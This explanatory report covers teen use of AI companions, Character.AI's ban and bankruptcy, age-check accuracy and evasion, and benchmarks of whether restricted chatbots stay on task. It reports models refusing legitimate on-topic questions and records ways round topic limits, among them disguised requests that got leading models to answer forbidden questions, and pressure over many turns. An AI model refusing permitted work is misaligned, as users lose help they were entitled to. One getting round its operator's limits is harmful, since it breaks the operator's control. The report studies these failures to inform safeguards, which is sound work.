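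In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers in Sydney acknowledged that the ban was meant to protect teenagers but said it had also silenced their playful and expressive experiments. Stories preserves only some of that creative activity.

The Drexel posts also contain reasons to restrict companions. One person described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people, and another had a panic attack when they woke up to find the site down. The panic attack could be evidence that losing access is harmful, or evidence of the dependence that a ban aims to prevent. Someone who calls a chatbot a coping resource may be describing real help, dependence or both.

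Namvarpour and colleagues can't tell how common these experiences are, because their keywords favoured posts about attachment and distress, and Reddit users are not typical teenagers. The theme that includes reactions to restrictions appears in 401 of the 3,930 posts (10 per cent), but it also covers teenagers' vulnerability more generally, so this is not the share of posters who objected to a ban.

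Some users copied their chat histories or rebuilt characters on other services. One said a recreated character would not feel like the same companion. The researchers recommend letting users export their histories and memories to give them more control over how a relationship ends. For a minor under a ban, an export would soften the loss but also make it easier to move to another service.

### The bankruptcy and the 2.1 million accounts

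Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer.

The company's finances were already very weak before the ban. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and the ban was in force for only the last five weeks of that year. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

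The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that protecting minors ruins a companion business. It also doesn't show whether the ban helped the teenagers, because it could have helped them whether or not the company made money.

*42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the states, the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The number of minors' accounts is close to the roughly two million under-18s whom the ban affected, but this does not necessarily mean that hardly any of them left.

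But the earlier figure was for users, and the states counted accounts. The ban let minors keep their accounts, so the 2.1 million may include teenagers who never returned. It may also leave out teenagers who registered as adults. A useful figure would be the number of minors who messaged a character each week before and after the ban.

The company's records may be enough to work this out. They include chats, profiles and the risk scores Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one bidder offered $10 million for the accounts and chat logs. An independent body could produce weekly totals from the records without giving a buyer access to children's conversations.

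### Data that would show the ban's effect

Company records alone would not show what teenagers did on other services or how they felt. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across services and compare them with similar people who kept their access. The age limit provides a suitable comparison. In November 2025, a user aged seventeen and a half lost open-ended chat, while one aged eighteen and a half kept it. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, then:

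effect of the ban = change in the younger group − change in the older group

In an invented example, the share of the younger group with serious distress falls from 10 to 9 per cent over four months, while the share of the older group rises from 9 to 10 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, a fall of 2 percentage points. The younger group alone would show a fall of only 1 point. Researchers would have to group people by their true ages, since a seventeen-year-old who passes as an adult can still chat.

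The comparison would last only a few months because the younger users regain access when they turn 18. That change is a second natural experiment, in which researchers can check whether sleep, loneliness and time with friends get worse.

Researchers could distinguish brief grief from lasting harm by measuring outcomes one week and three months after open-ended chat is removed. Questionnaires could cover distress and emotional dependence, but severe self-harm is rare enough that researchers would also need hospital records. The results would be most informative if researchers also measured how much time teenagers spend in open-ended chat on every service.

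| Interpretation | Open-ended chat across all services | Harm compared with the older group |
|---|---|---|
| Harm fell | Falls | Falls, perhaps after an early rise |
| Harm moved | Falls on Character.AI but rises elsewhere | Little change |
| Harm rose | Falls, or moves to less safe services | Rises and stays higher |
| Chat was doing little harm on average | Falls | Little change |

A survey that measured only distress could not distinguish the second result from the fourth, even though the second would favour applying the same limit to every service and the fourth would favour lifting it.

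## How well age checks work and how they are evaded

A limit for under-18s can protect only those the service identifies as under 18. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, a limit did more good than harm when the service identified 80 per cent of minors, and slightly more harm than good at 60 per cent. Real age checks identify fewer than 60 per cent of minors in some cases and more than 80 per cent in others, depending on the method, the user's exact age and whether the user is trying to evade the check.

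### Four ways to establish an age

The simplest age check is to ask users how old they are. ChatGPT asks new users for their age but never asked the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers to prove theirs. Self-declaration requires adults to reveal almost nothing private, but it fails whenever a child gives a false answer. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in 2024 that 22 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds claimed on social media to be 18 or over.

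An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so a service can use it to tell someone a month short of 18 from someone a month past it. Comparing the document's photograph with a live selfie makes a borrowed document harder to use. But First Nations people, new migrants and younger users are less likely to hold official identification, according to *Part D* (2025) of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, conducted for the Australian government. An eighteen-year-old who has never driven or travelled abroad may have no easy way to prove she is an adult.

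Facial age estimation needs no document. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service compares the estimate with a pass mark, and most providers then delete the image. A few systems in the Australian trial used voice or hand movements instead, but these were less mature. The basic weakness of all these methods is that people born on the same day can look or sound years apart.

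The last method predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI's model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can change, so ChatGPT may later move an adult's account into the teen version. Most users don't have to do anything, but the method needs some account history, which new accounts don't have.

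### Facial estimates near the age limit

Australia tested these methods before its social media ban for under-16s took effect. The government announcement *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* reports that the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and calls age assurance "practical and achievable".

The results for faces are less encouraging near an age limit. The trial ran more than 27,000 facial image tests, mostly on school students. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, which is very good for an estimate from a selfie, but a 15-year-old could still easily pass as 16. The table shows how often six providers' systems judged people to be 16 or over.

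| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

The systems evidently tended to judge teenagers older than they were, since fewer than half of fifteen-year-olds would have passed if overestimates and underestimates had been equally common. The figures would have been worse if the trial had included two providers that performed poorly at this age. Even the official figures need some care, because the trial's text gives wrongful rejection rates of 8.5 per cent for 16-year-olds and 2.6 per cent for 17-year-olds, while its results table gives 13.9 and 8.7 per cent.

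This part of the trial's report does not give the same breakdown for an age limit of 18, which is the limit that matters for most chatbot rules. The average error was smaller for seventeen-year-olds (2.4 years) than for fifteen-year-olds (3.0 years), so a seventeen-year-old might pass as 18 somewhat less often than a fifteen-year-old passed as 16, but a simple test of whether a face looks 18 would still let many seventeen-year-olds through.

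The Age Assurance Technology Trial addresses estimation errors with a buffer around the age limit. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or over, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for a document or another check. The trial's *Part F* examines such combinations and reports that they can reduce errors. Buffers work well for a forty-year-old, who can pass with a selfie, but badly for a nineteen-year-old, who will usually have to show a document such as a passport.

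In the Age Assurance Technology Trial, 45 per cent of ten-year-olds, 47 per cent of eleven-year-olds and 63 per cent of twelve-year-olds passed a gate for over-13s. These results contradict the trial's claim about buffers, which is that such a gate reliably rejects children aged 11 and 12. They also support the complaint in *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* (2025) that the technology has "significant gaps and margins of error". That complaint comes from Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group that is not a neutral party.

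The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a larger, continuing test. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran age-estimation software on about eleven million official photographs: visa pictures, arrest mugshots, border crossings and immigration applications. In the August 2025 update, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years. The program with the 10.5-year error, which occurred on visa photographs, was wrong by only 2.8 years on mugshots. A vendor's accuracy on one set of pictures may therefore reveal little about how its product will handle a teenager's selfie taken in poor light.

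An average error also hides the most important mistakes, which are large overestimates of a child's age. NIST measures these with a "Challenge 25" test, which counts how often the software judges a minor to be 25 or over. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that rates on application photographs ran from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent when the evaluation began in May 2024. By 15 May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7 per cent, with a margin of error of 1 point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This fast progress makes a pass mark of 25 quite safe, but that mark requires nearly every adult in their early twenties to prove their age some other way.

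NIST's photographs also come from people who were not trying to fool the software, so these rates describe honest users. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test make-up, disguises or attempts to show the camera something other than a live face.

### Who the errors fall on

Accuracy varies with skin tone. In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for those in the middle of the scale and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The trial judged this acceptable under a rule of thumb from US employment law that no group's result should differ from the others' by more than about a fifth.

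That test is generous. The error for the darkest-skinned group was 18 per cent larger than for the lightest, only just inside the limit, and the group supplied about 2,300 of the 23,000 samples. Average error also does not distinguish between judging a fifteen-year-old to be 20, which leaves her unprotected, and judging a twenty-year-old to be 15, which means an adult has to hand over a document. The trial also reported more wrongful passes among users with darker skin and those aged 16 to 20, which suggests that darker-skinned teenagers are more likely to go unprotected. The trial found no consistent evidence of worse performance for First Nations Australians, but it tested too few of them to be confident.

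Accuracy also varies by sex. Biometric Update reports that one new program in NIST's May 2026 results wrongly rejected 6 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men, and these were among the best results so far. Hanaoka and colleagues found that sex, region of birth, image quality and age all affected accuracy, and that no program was best for everyone. A company can't solve the problem just by buying the top-ranked product, because it may not be the most accurate one for that company's users.

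### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI has explained how its age prediction works but has not published its error rate. The main figure comes from a leak. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At ChatGPT's scale, that would mean millions of misclassified minors.

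There is no published rate for how often age checks mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom ChatGPT had put in the teen version, some of whom saw the request to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. Such complaints can't show how many adults are affected. OpenAI has said that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure, so it has presumably accepted more of these errors to miss fewer minors.

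The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on the harder case of a child who has claimed to be an adult. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days while posing as young adolescents. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, both during and after school hours. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated this age correctly in its replies, but it never moved an account to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

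This result is worrying for parents, who might take a reply suited to a 13-year-old as a sign that the teen protections are on. However, it can't be read as an error rate, because the institute used only a few accounts, adults wrote the messages, and a system that relies on long-term patterns may need more than a week. Still, a week is long enough for a teenager to have some of the conversations that the limits are meant to prevent.

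The two findings can both be true if most teenagers give their real age, even though a system that misses only 12 per cent of minors should have caught some of these accounts. Suppose that 88 of every 100 minors on ChatGPT give their real age and 12 claim to be adults. A system that accepted every stated age would miss exactly 12 per cent of minors without detecting any false ages. If the leaked figure includes teenagers who gave their real age, it may reflect their honesty more than the quality of the prediction. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the miss rate for minors who registered as adults.

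Character.AI disclosed even less when it announced its ban. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, said its plan for verifying ages was "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The company's interim method was a crude form of behavioural prediction that estimated users' ages from the characters they chose. It would presumably misclassify some adults who choose cartoon characters and some teenagers who choose characters popular with adults.

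### The errors among 1,000 users

Error rates that sound small can produce surprising results when most users are adults. In an illustrative service with 1,000 users, 100 are minors. Its age check misses 10 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It therefore:

- restricts 90 minors and leaves 10 unrestricted;
- restricts 45 of the 900 adults.

Of the 135 people restricted, 45 are adults, or one in three. If the same check were applied to Character.AI's 20 million users, who included a similar share of minors, it would leave 200,000 minors unrestricted and restrict 900,000 adults.

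The company can reduce either error by moving the pass mark, but only by increasing the other. NIST defines the two rates by the age a person really is and the age the system requires. To see how they trade off, assume that the system's estimates are centred on the true age *a* and spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If the pass mark is *T*, the chance that the person passes is:

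chance of passing = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table uses σ = 2.5 years, which corresponds to an average error of 2 years, about the same as that of the best programs in NIST's August 2025 results.

| Pass mark | 17-year-olds wrongly passed | 20-year-olds wrongly restricted | 30-year-olds wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 18 | 34% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
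| Looks 21 | 5% | 66% | Under 0.1% |
| Looks 25 | Under 0.1% | 98% | 2% |

Raising the estimated age needed to pass from 18 to 21 keeps out most seventeen-year-olds, but nearly all of the burden falls on young adults. Real systems do worse with teenagers than this model predicts, since the Australian ones tended to overestimate teenagers' ages.

The same trade can be followed among the 1,000 users. These rates are invented, apart from the middle row, which repeats the example above.

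| Setting | Minors left unrestricted | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of all restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (misses 20%, wrongly flags 2%) | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| Middle (misses 10%, wrongly flags 5%) | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Strict (misses 2%, wrongly flags 15%) | 2 | 135 | 58% |

The strict setting denies normal service to 90 more adults to protect the last eight minors, or about 11 adults per minor. Whether that setting is the right one depends on what the restriction takes away. Adults lose little if it removes only a chatbot's flattery, but more if it removes open-ended chat altogether.

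The mix of users matters as much as the quality of the check. Half of the committed Character.AI fans whom Blake and colleagues studied were minors. If the same were true of the 1,000 users, the middle setting would restrict 450 of the 500 minors and only 25 of the 500 adults, so 95 per cent of the restricted users would be minors. An age check that seems heavy-handed on a general-purpose assistant might be reasonable on an app that mainly attracts teenagers.

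Appeals correct some mistakes and create others. If 30 of the 45 restricted adults prove their age with a document, 15 remain restricted. But if 5 of the 90 restricted minors also win an appeal, perhaps with an older sibling's help, the number of unrestricted minors rises from 10 to 15.

### Evasion: attempts and successes

The number of minors who get past age checks matters most, but statistics on evasion often count attempts, or people who might be attempting it. Ofcom's figure of 22 per cent does measure successful evasion, because those children had accounts with adult ages. However, it covers social media rather than chatbots, and it predates the UK's stricter age checks.

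A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another place, so a website may apply that place's rules. Ofcom reported that daily use of VPN apps more than doubled after the UK began requiring strong age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, then fell back during the autumn. The rise shows that people reacted to the law, but not how many of them were children or how many children reached content the law was meant to keep from them. Many adults also dislike showing identification to a pornography site.

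VPNs can defeat an age check that a company applies only in one country or state, which is a weakness for laws like New York's. They do much less against a company that applies the same age prediction worldwide, as OpenAI does, because the account and its history stay the same wherever the user appears to be.

Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Calculating an evasion rate would also require the number of under-16s who kept an account or opened another. The blocked accounts could belong to far fewer than 750,000 children, since one child may have had several.

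Account borrowing is harder to count because the company sees nothing unusual. A document check confirms only who was present at the time, so someone else could be typing the messages a month later. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. This spares adults further scrutiny, but it also removes the system most likely to detect that a younger brother has taken over the account. Continuing to predict age on verified accounts would catch some of these cases, but it would also bother adults who have already proved their age.

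OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed a planned mode for adult content when the company briefed them on it in January 2026, partly because they thought minors would find ways around the protections, The Decoder reports. An age check that stops most minors, who won't try hard to evade it, can still reduce harm, provided the few who get through are not the ones most at risk. With companion chatbots there is reason to fear that they are, since a teenager who is deeply attached to a character has the strongest motive to lie about her age.

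### What age checks cost in privacy

An error-prone age check most harms the adults it mistakes for minors, because they have to supply an image of their face or a document to get their service back. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Unlike a stolen password, which can be changed, a passport photograph with a name and date of birth remains useful to fraudsters for years.

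One way to protect selfies and identity documents from theft is not to keep them. OpenAI says that Persona, the company that checks its users' ages, deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users may cover the identification numbers on a document before they upload it. These rules limit how much a thief could take at any one time, but the images can still exist for up to a week, and users have to trust that Persona deletes them.

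Some designs avoid collecting the data. In the Australian trial, some systems estimated age on the user's own phone, so the picture never left it. One used hand movements to estimate whether a user was an adult, without an image of their face. Others could send a website an answer such as "over 18: yes" without a name or birthday. If the provider that checks the document is not told which website requested the answer, and the website does not receive the user's identity, neither has a record linking that identity to a romantic chatbot.

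Privacy can conflict with accountability, however, because an answer that reveals nothing about the person is hard to audit, and a regulator may want evidence that the company carried out the check. Some providers in the trial were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how an individual had proved their age, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*. The trial warned that this could lead to needless data collection. Regularly testing the system with volunteers of known age would be a sensible compromise, because it shows whether the system works without keeping records on everyone else.

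Behavioural prediction examines everyone's habits, including those of adults who will never face a document check, though it can seem the least intrusive method because most users never notice it. OpenAI lets eligible users avoid this continuing analysis of how they use ChatGPT by verifying their age with Persona, through a one-off check of their face or document.

### Adults who need protection

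Even a perfect age check would not have protected adults such as Sophie Rottenberg. Age is at best a rough guide to vulnerability, since most seventeen-year-olds come to no harm from chatbots and some adults do.

One proposal is to detect vulnerability directly, from signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment in a user's messages. The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Take the 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and suppose a detector for them is exactly as accurate as the age check in the worked example, catching 90 per cent and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users:

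- 1,500 show these signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them;
- 998,500 do not, and it flags 49,925 of them.

Only 2.6 per cent of the users flagged by the detector would be in crisis, while two-thirds of those flagged by the age check would be minors. The detector is no less accurate than the age check, but people in crisis are much rarer than minors. For two-thirds of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,500 users who are not in crisis.

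ChatGPT's current behaviour suggests that such a low rate will be difficult to achieve. The Youth AI Safety Institute gave it 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the institute's experts thought did not call for a crisis resource, and ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. Its alerts to parents were sometimes slow. Before the launch of the teen version, an account that sent 541 prompts warranting crisis resources over several weeks produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. A later account produced two alerts within an hour of the relevant tests. OpenAI may limit repeated alerts on purpose, so the number of alerts may understate the number of messages it detected.

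Vulnerability also differs from age in ways that better software can't fix. It can change within months, while a date of birth never changes. An adult who thinks the system has wrongly flagged them as vulnerable has no document, like a passport, to prove otherwise. People can also hide or retract signs of distress, and more would do so if admitting to suicidal thoughts meant losing a favourite chatbot. When one of the institute's testers described three sleepless days and hearing voices, then said it had been a joke, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory.

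This makes detection much better suited to offering help than to imposing limits. Showing a crisis line to 50,000 people who do not need it is a small nuisance, although the institute warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals that appear too often. Taking open-ended chat away from those 50,000 would be a serious mistake, and a few people who do need help could suffer the kind of sudden loss that worried Jodi Halpern. Detection also requires a company to infer and keep some record of people's mental health, which is more sensitive information than a date of birth.

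The alternative is to give adults some of the same protections without working out who needs them. A rule that a chatbot may not claim to love its user or to be conscious requires neither an age check nor a diagnosis, and it restricts healthy adults fairly little unless they want a romantic companion. A time cap is harder to justify for adults, but a service could let people set their own cap in advance, while they are feeling well, and make them wait a day before lifting it. Voluntary limits respect adults' choices, though the people most attached to a chatbot are probably the least likely to set them.

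## Whether a restricted chatbot stays on its task

An age check only determines which version of a chatbot a teenager gets. A version meant to help only with fractions still has to stay on that task, even though the language model behind it can usually do other things, such as write love letters.

In an invented example, a thirteen-year-old is using a chatbot that teaches fractions. She asks how to add 2/3 and 1/4, which is on topic, and then whether a shark would beat a bear, which is off topic. Later she writes, "I don't get question 6 and my stepdad will hit me again if I fail." She is asking for help with maths and also disclosing that she is in danger.

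### Four ways to restrict a chatbot

The cheapest method is a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the model processes before the user's messages. The prompt might tell the model to help with fractions and decline everything else. The model will answer the addition question and will probably follow the instruction to decline the one about the shark. Its response to the disclosure depends on whether the prompt mentions emergencies. If it doesn't, the model may draw on its general safety training and respond with concern, or it may take the prompt literally and discuss only question 6.

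A separate topic classifier checks each message before it reaches the chatbot's model. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe one from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They had GPT-4o write pairs of system prompts and user messages, then trained small models to judge whether each message was relevant to its system prompt. The classifier gives each message a score, and the operator decides, as with a content filter, what score triggers a refusal or sends the message elsewhere.

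On about 17,000 generated pairs, the paper's best classifier caught 99 per cent of off-topic messages, and 99 per cent of the messages it flagged were off topic. GPT-4o with instructions alone caught 97 per cent, and 94 per cent of the messages it flagged were off topic. Real pupils' messages would probably be harder to classify than generated ones. In the example, the classifier would pass the addition question and block the shark message. The disclosure might pass because it mentions question 6, or it might get a standard refusal.

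Operators can also train the model itself to decline off-topic requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this on small models that are now old. In two experiments, models fine-tuned on examples of good answers and refusals refused 95 and 99 per cent of off-topic requests of the kinds in the examples, but only 28 and 52 per cent of other kinds. With a system prompt alone, the models refused 42 and 28 per cent of those other kinds.

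Fine-tuning worked much better when the examples were more varied. A method called circuit breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, refused 79 and 96 per cent of the unfamiliar ones but was difficult to tune. A tutor trained this way would answer the addition question, and would refuse the shark question more reliably if its training included general knowledge questions. But it may also have learned to say "I cannot answer that" to a frightened child, and the operator would have to retrain it to change that.

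A scripted chatbot can't talk about anything outside its script, because a designer writes the replies in advance and software selects one using buttons, keywords or a classifier. A scripted tutor can explain addition if the script covers it, but it has no reply about sharks. Scripting comes closest to New York's "unable to respond" wording, but the tutor can't explain a mistake that the designer didn't anticipate. A careful designer would include a reply for disclosures of violence, because without one the tutor would respond to the girl's disclosure with a hint about question 6.

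Subtle changes of subject are harder to catch than obvious ones. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) created 1,080 conversations in fields such as banking and travel, then inserted remarks intended to lead the chatbot off topic. After a chatbot has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is plainly off topic, while a question about Miami's best beaches follows naturally but is still outside the chatbot's job. A pupil's move from homework to her own troubles is likely to be subtle in the same way. GPT-4 Turbo, given only instructions, deflected 74 per cent of machine-written remarks but only 53 per cent of those written by people. A model trained on the conversations deflected 99 and 75 per cent respectively. The human-written test was small, with five remarks for each of 20 banking conversations.

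### Permitted purposes and forbidden content

A content filter blocks only what is on its list of forbidden content, whereas a task-bounded chatbot should refuse everything outside its permitted purposes. The two differ most on messages that nobody foresaw. If a dangerous new challenge spreads among teenagers, a filter without a category for it may let messages about it through, while a chatbot limited to teaching fractions should refuse to discuss it because it has nothing to do with fractions.

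There is some evidence that classifiers trained only to judge relevance can also catch harmful requests. Chua and colleagues tested two such classifiers on harmful requests from a standard test, and they flagged 83 and 99 per cent of them as off topic for chatbots with narrow purposes. But rejecting everything off topic also blocks urgent messages and harmless ones that nobody foresaw. This approach also requires a fairly narrow purpose, since no message is off topic for a chatbot meant to "chat about anything".

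Operators often give a chatbot a list of permitted requests and a list of forbidden ones. *COMPASS*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, tested this arrangement with 5,920 requests across eight industries. The models handled over 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13 to 40 per cent of forbidden ones. An operator who tests a new tutor only with questions about fractions could easily miss a failure to refuse forbidden requests.

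### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether chatbots stay within a set purpose. It covered 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six commercial ones. Using system prompts alone, the researchers turned each model into 21 chatbots, each limited to one role, such as bank helper, travel booker or language tutor. Each prompt described the chatbot's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist manipulation, and what to say when a request was out of scope, with examples of good replies.

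Each chatbot received 50 on-topic questions in English, which ChatGPT had written and three people had checked. The plain off-topic requests were 3,351 short exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and world religions. Another language model made the disguised versions by rewriting these questions to look like part of the chatbot's job without changing their content. For example, the bank helper might receive a chemistry question written as banking paperwork.

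The researchers combined the results into one score. If *A* is the percentage of on-topic questions accepted and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates, then:

score = 2*AR* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

A chatbot that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. The table shows the English results for the commercial models and some of the open-weight ones.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
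|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
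| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The best commercial models did well, but cheaper ones, which a small tutoring company might choose, often did badly. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer, which would make it a frustrating tutor. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every plain off-topic question but refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because they looked like attempts at manipulation. Despite the leading models' high scores, the researchers got versions of ChatGPT and Claude Opus to answer a forbidden coding question by disguising it further.

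All these models are outdated, and nobody appears to have published the same test for their successors. Newer models may well do better, but the results vary too much for an operator to assume so without testing.

Lei and colleagues tried a simple remedy, adding a line after each user message that told the model to return to its system prompt. With this line, Llama-3.3 refused 85 per cent of disguised requests, up from 4 per cent, and still accepted 98 per cent of on-topic questions. But the same line reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of on-topic questions from 97 to 57 per cent. Training a small Qwen-3 model on 2,000 examples backfired, cutting its refusals of plain off-topic questions from 60 to 3 per cent.

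Another option is to steer a model's activations, as Kirk and colleagues did to vary a chatbot's warmth. Steering produced modest to moderate gains in OffTopicEval. It looked more promising in *Steering to Say No* (2026), where it beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 tests on models that process images as well as text.

OffTopicEval is limited here mainly because it uses exam questions, which don't test whether a user could come to treat the chatbot as a friend. A chatbot can refuse every question about anatomy and still become a confidant. The language tutor's prompt, for example, describes it as a "companion" and permits it to role-play everyday situations, so a lonely pupil could tell it about her day in Spanish every evening without taking it outside its scope.

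### Requests that are partly on topic

Newer research has examined messages that a chatbot should answer only in part. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) created rules for chatbots at 30 invented companies and tested nine models on 900 requests, each involving at least two rules. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask about lunch options when the company allows product descriptions but forbids personal medical advice. The chatbot should describe the lunches without giving medical advice. Another language model checked each reply against a list of what the reply should include and avoid.

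Five of the models were also tested on the same rules one at a time, and made errors in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases. When a request combined the rules, their error rates were 16 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of all nine models, at 16 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 27 per cent. When a chatbot failed, it usually handled one part of the request correctly and the other incorrectly, for instance by withholding the permitted information along with the forbidden advice.

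The researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. But mixed requests are common. Of 1,000 real exchanges that people labelled for the study, 48 per cent involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong. The automated checker also missed about 30 per cent of the errors that people found, so the true error rates on the test were probably higher. Three working city-government chatbots in the United States failed 44 of 90 similar tests.

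The message about question 6 is a mixed request of this kind. A tutor that passes separate tests on fractions and on emergencies could still fail when a pupil raises both in one sentence.

### How small failure rates add up

A chatbot that rarely fails on one message can still be likely to fail at some point in a long conversation. If *p* is the chance that it answers any one off-topic request, the chance that it answers at least one of *n* such requests is:

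1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies this to the failure rates of three models on OffTopicEval's plain requests.

| Model | Failure rate per request | At least one failure in 10 | In 50 | In 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 1.62% | 15% | 56% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.86% | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Here *n* counts only off-topic requests, so a pupil who sticks to fractions may never make ten, while a bored or lonely pupil could make 200 within a term.

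The calculation assumes independence, meaning that each request has the same chance of failure whatever happened before. In practice, failures may cluster in certain conversations, because some subjects and some pupils' ways of writing are more likely to get past the restriction. If they do, then for the same average failure rate, more conversations will have no failures than the formula predicts, and a few will have many.

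One failure can also make the next more likely. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources chatbot just after it had answered one disguised off-topic request. With Llama-3.3, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6 to 53 per cent. With Mistral's model, it still refused plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 per cent.

A chatbot may become more likely to fail as a conversation goes on, even if it has not slipped earlier, as persona drift would suggest. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on 300 business policies and found that they followed the policies much less well when a user kept pushing over several turns. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example without such pressure, in which a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50 and it recommended $349 headphones eight turns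 later.

In contrast, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models retained key facts and instructions almost perfectly over hundreds of turns. The test mostly measured recall of facts, so the findings are compatible if models can repeat a rule more reliably than they can apply it.

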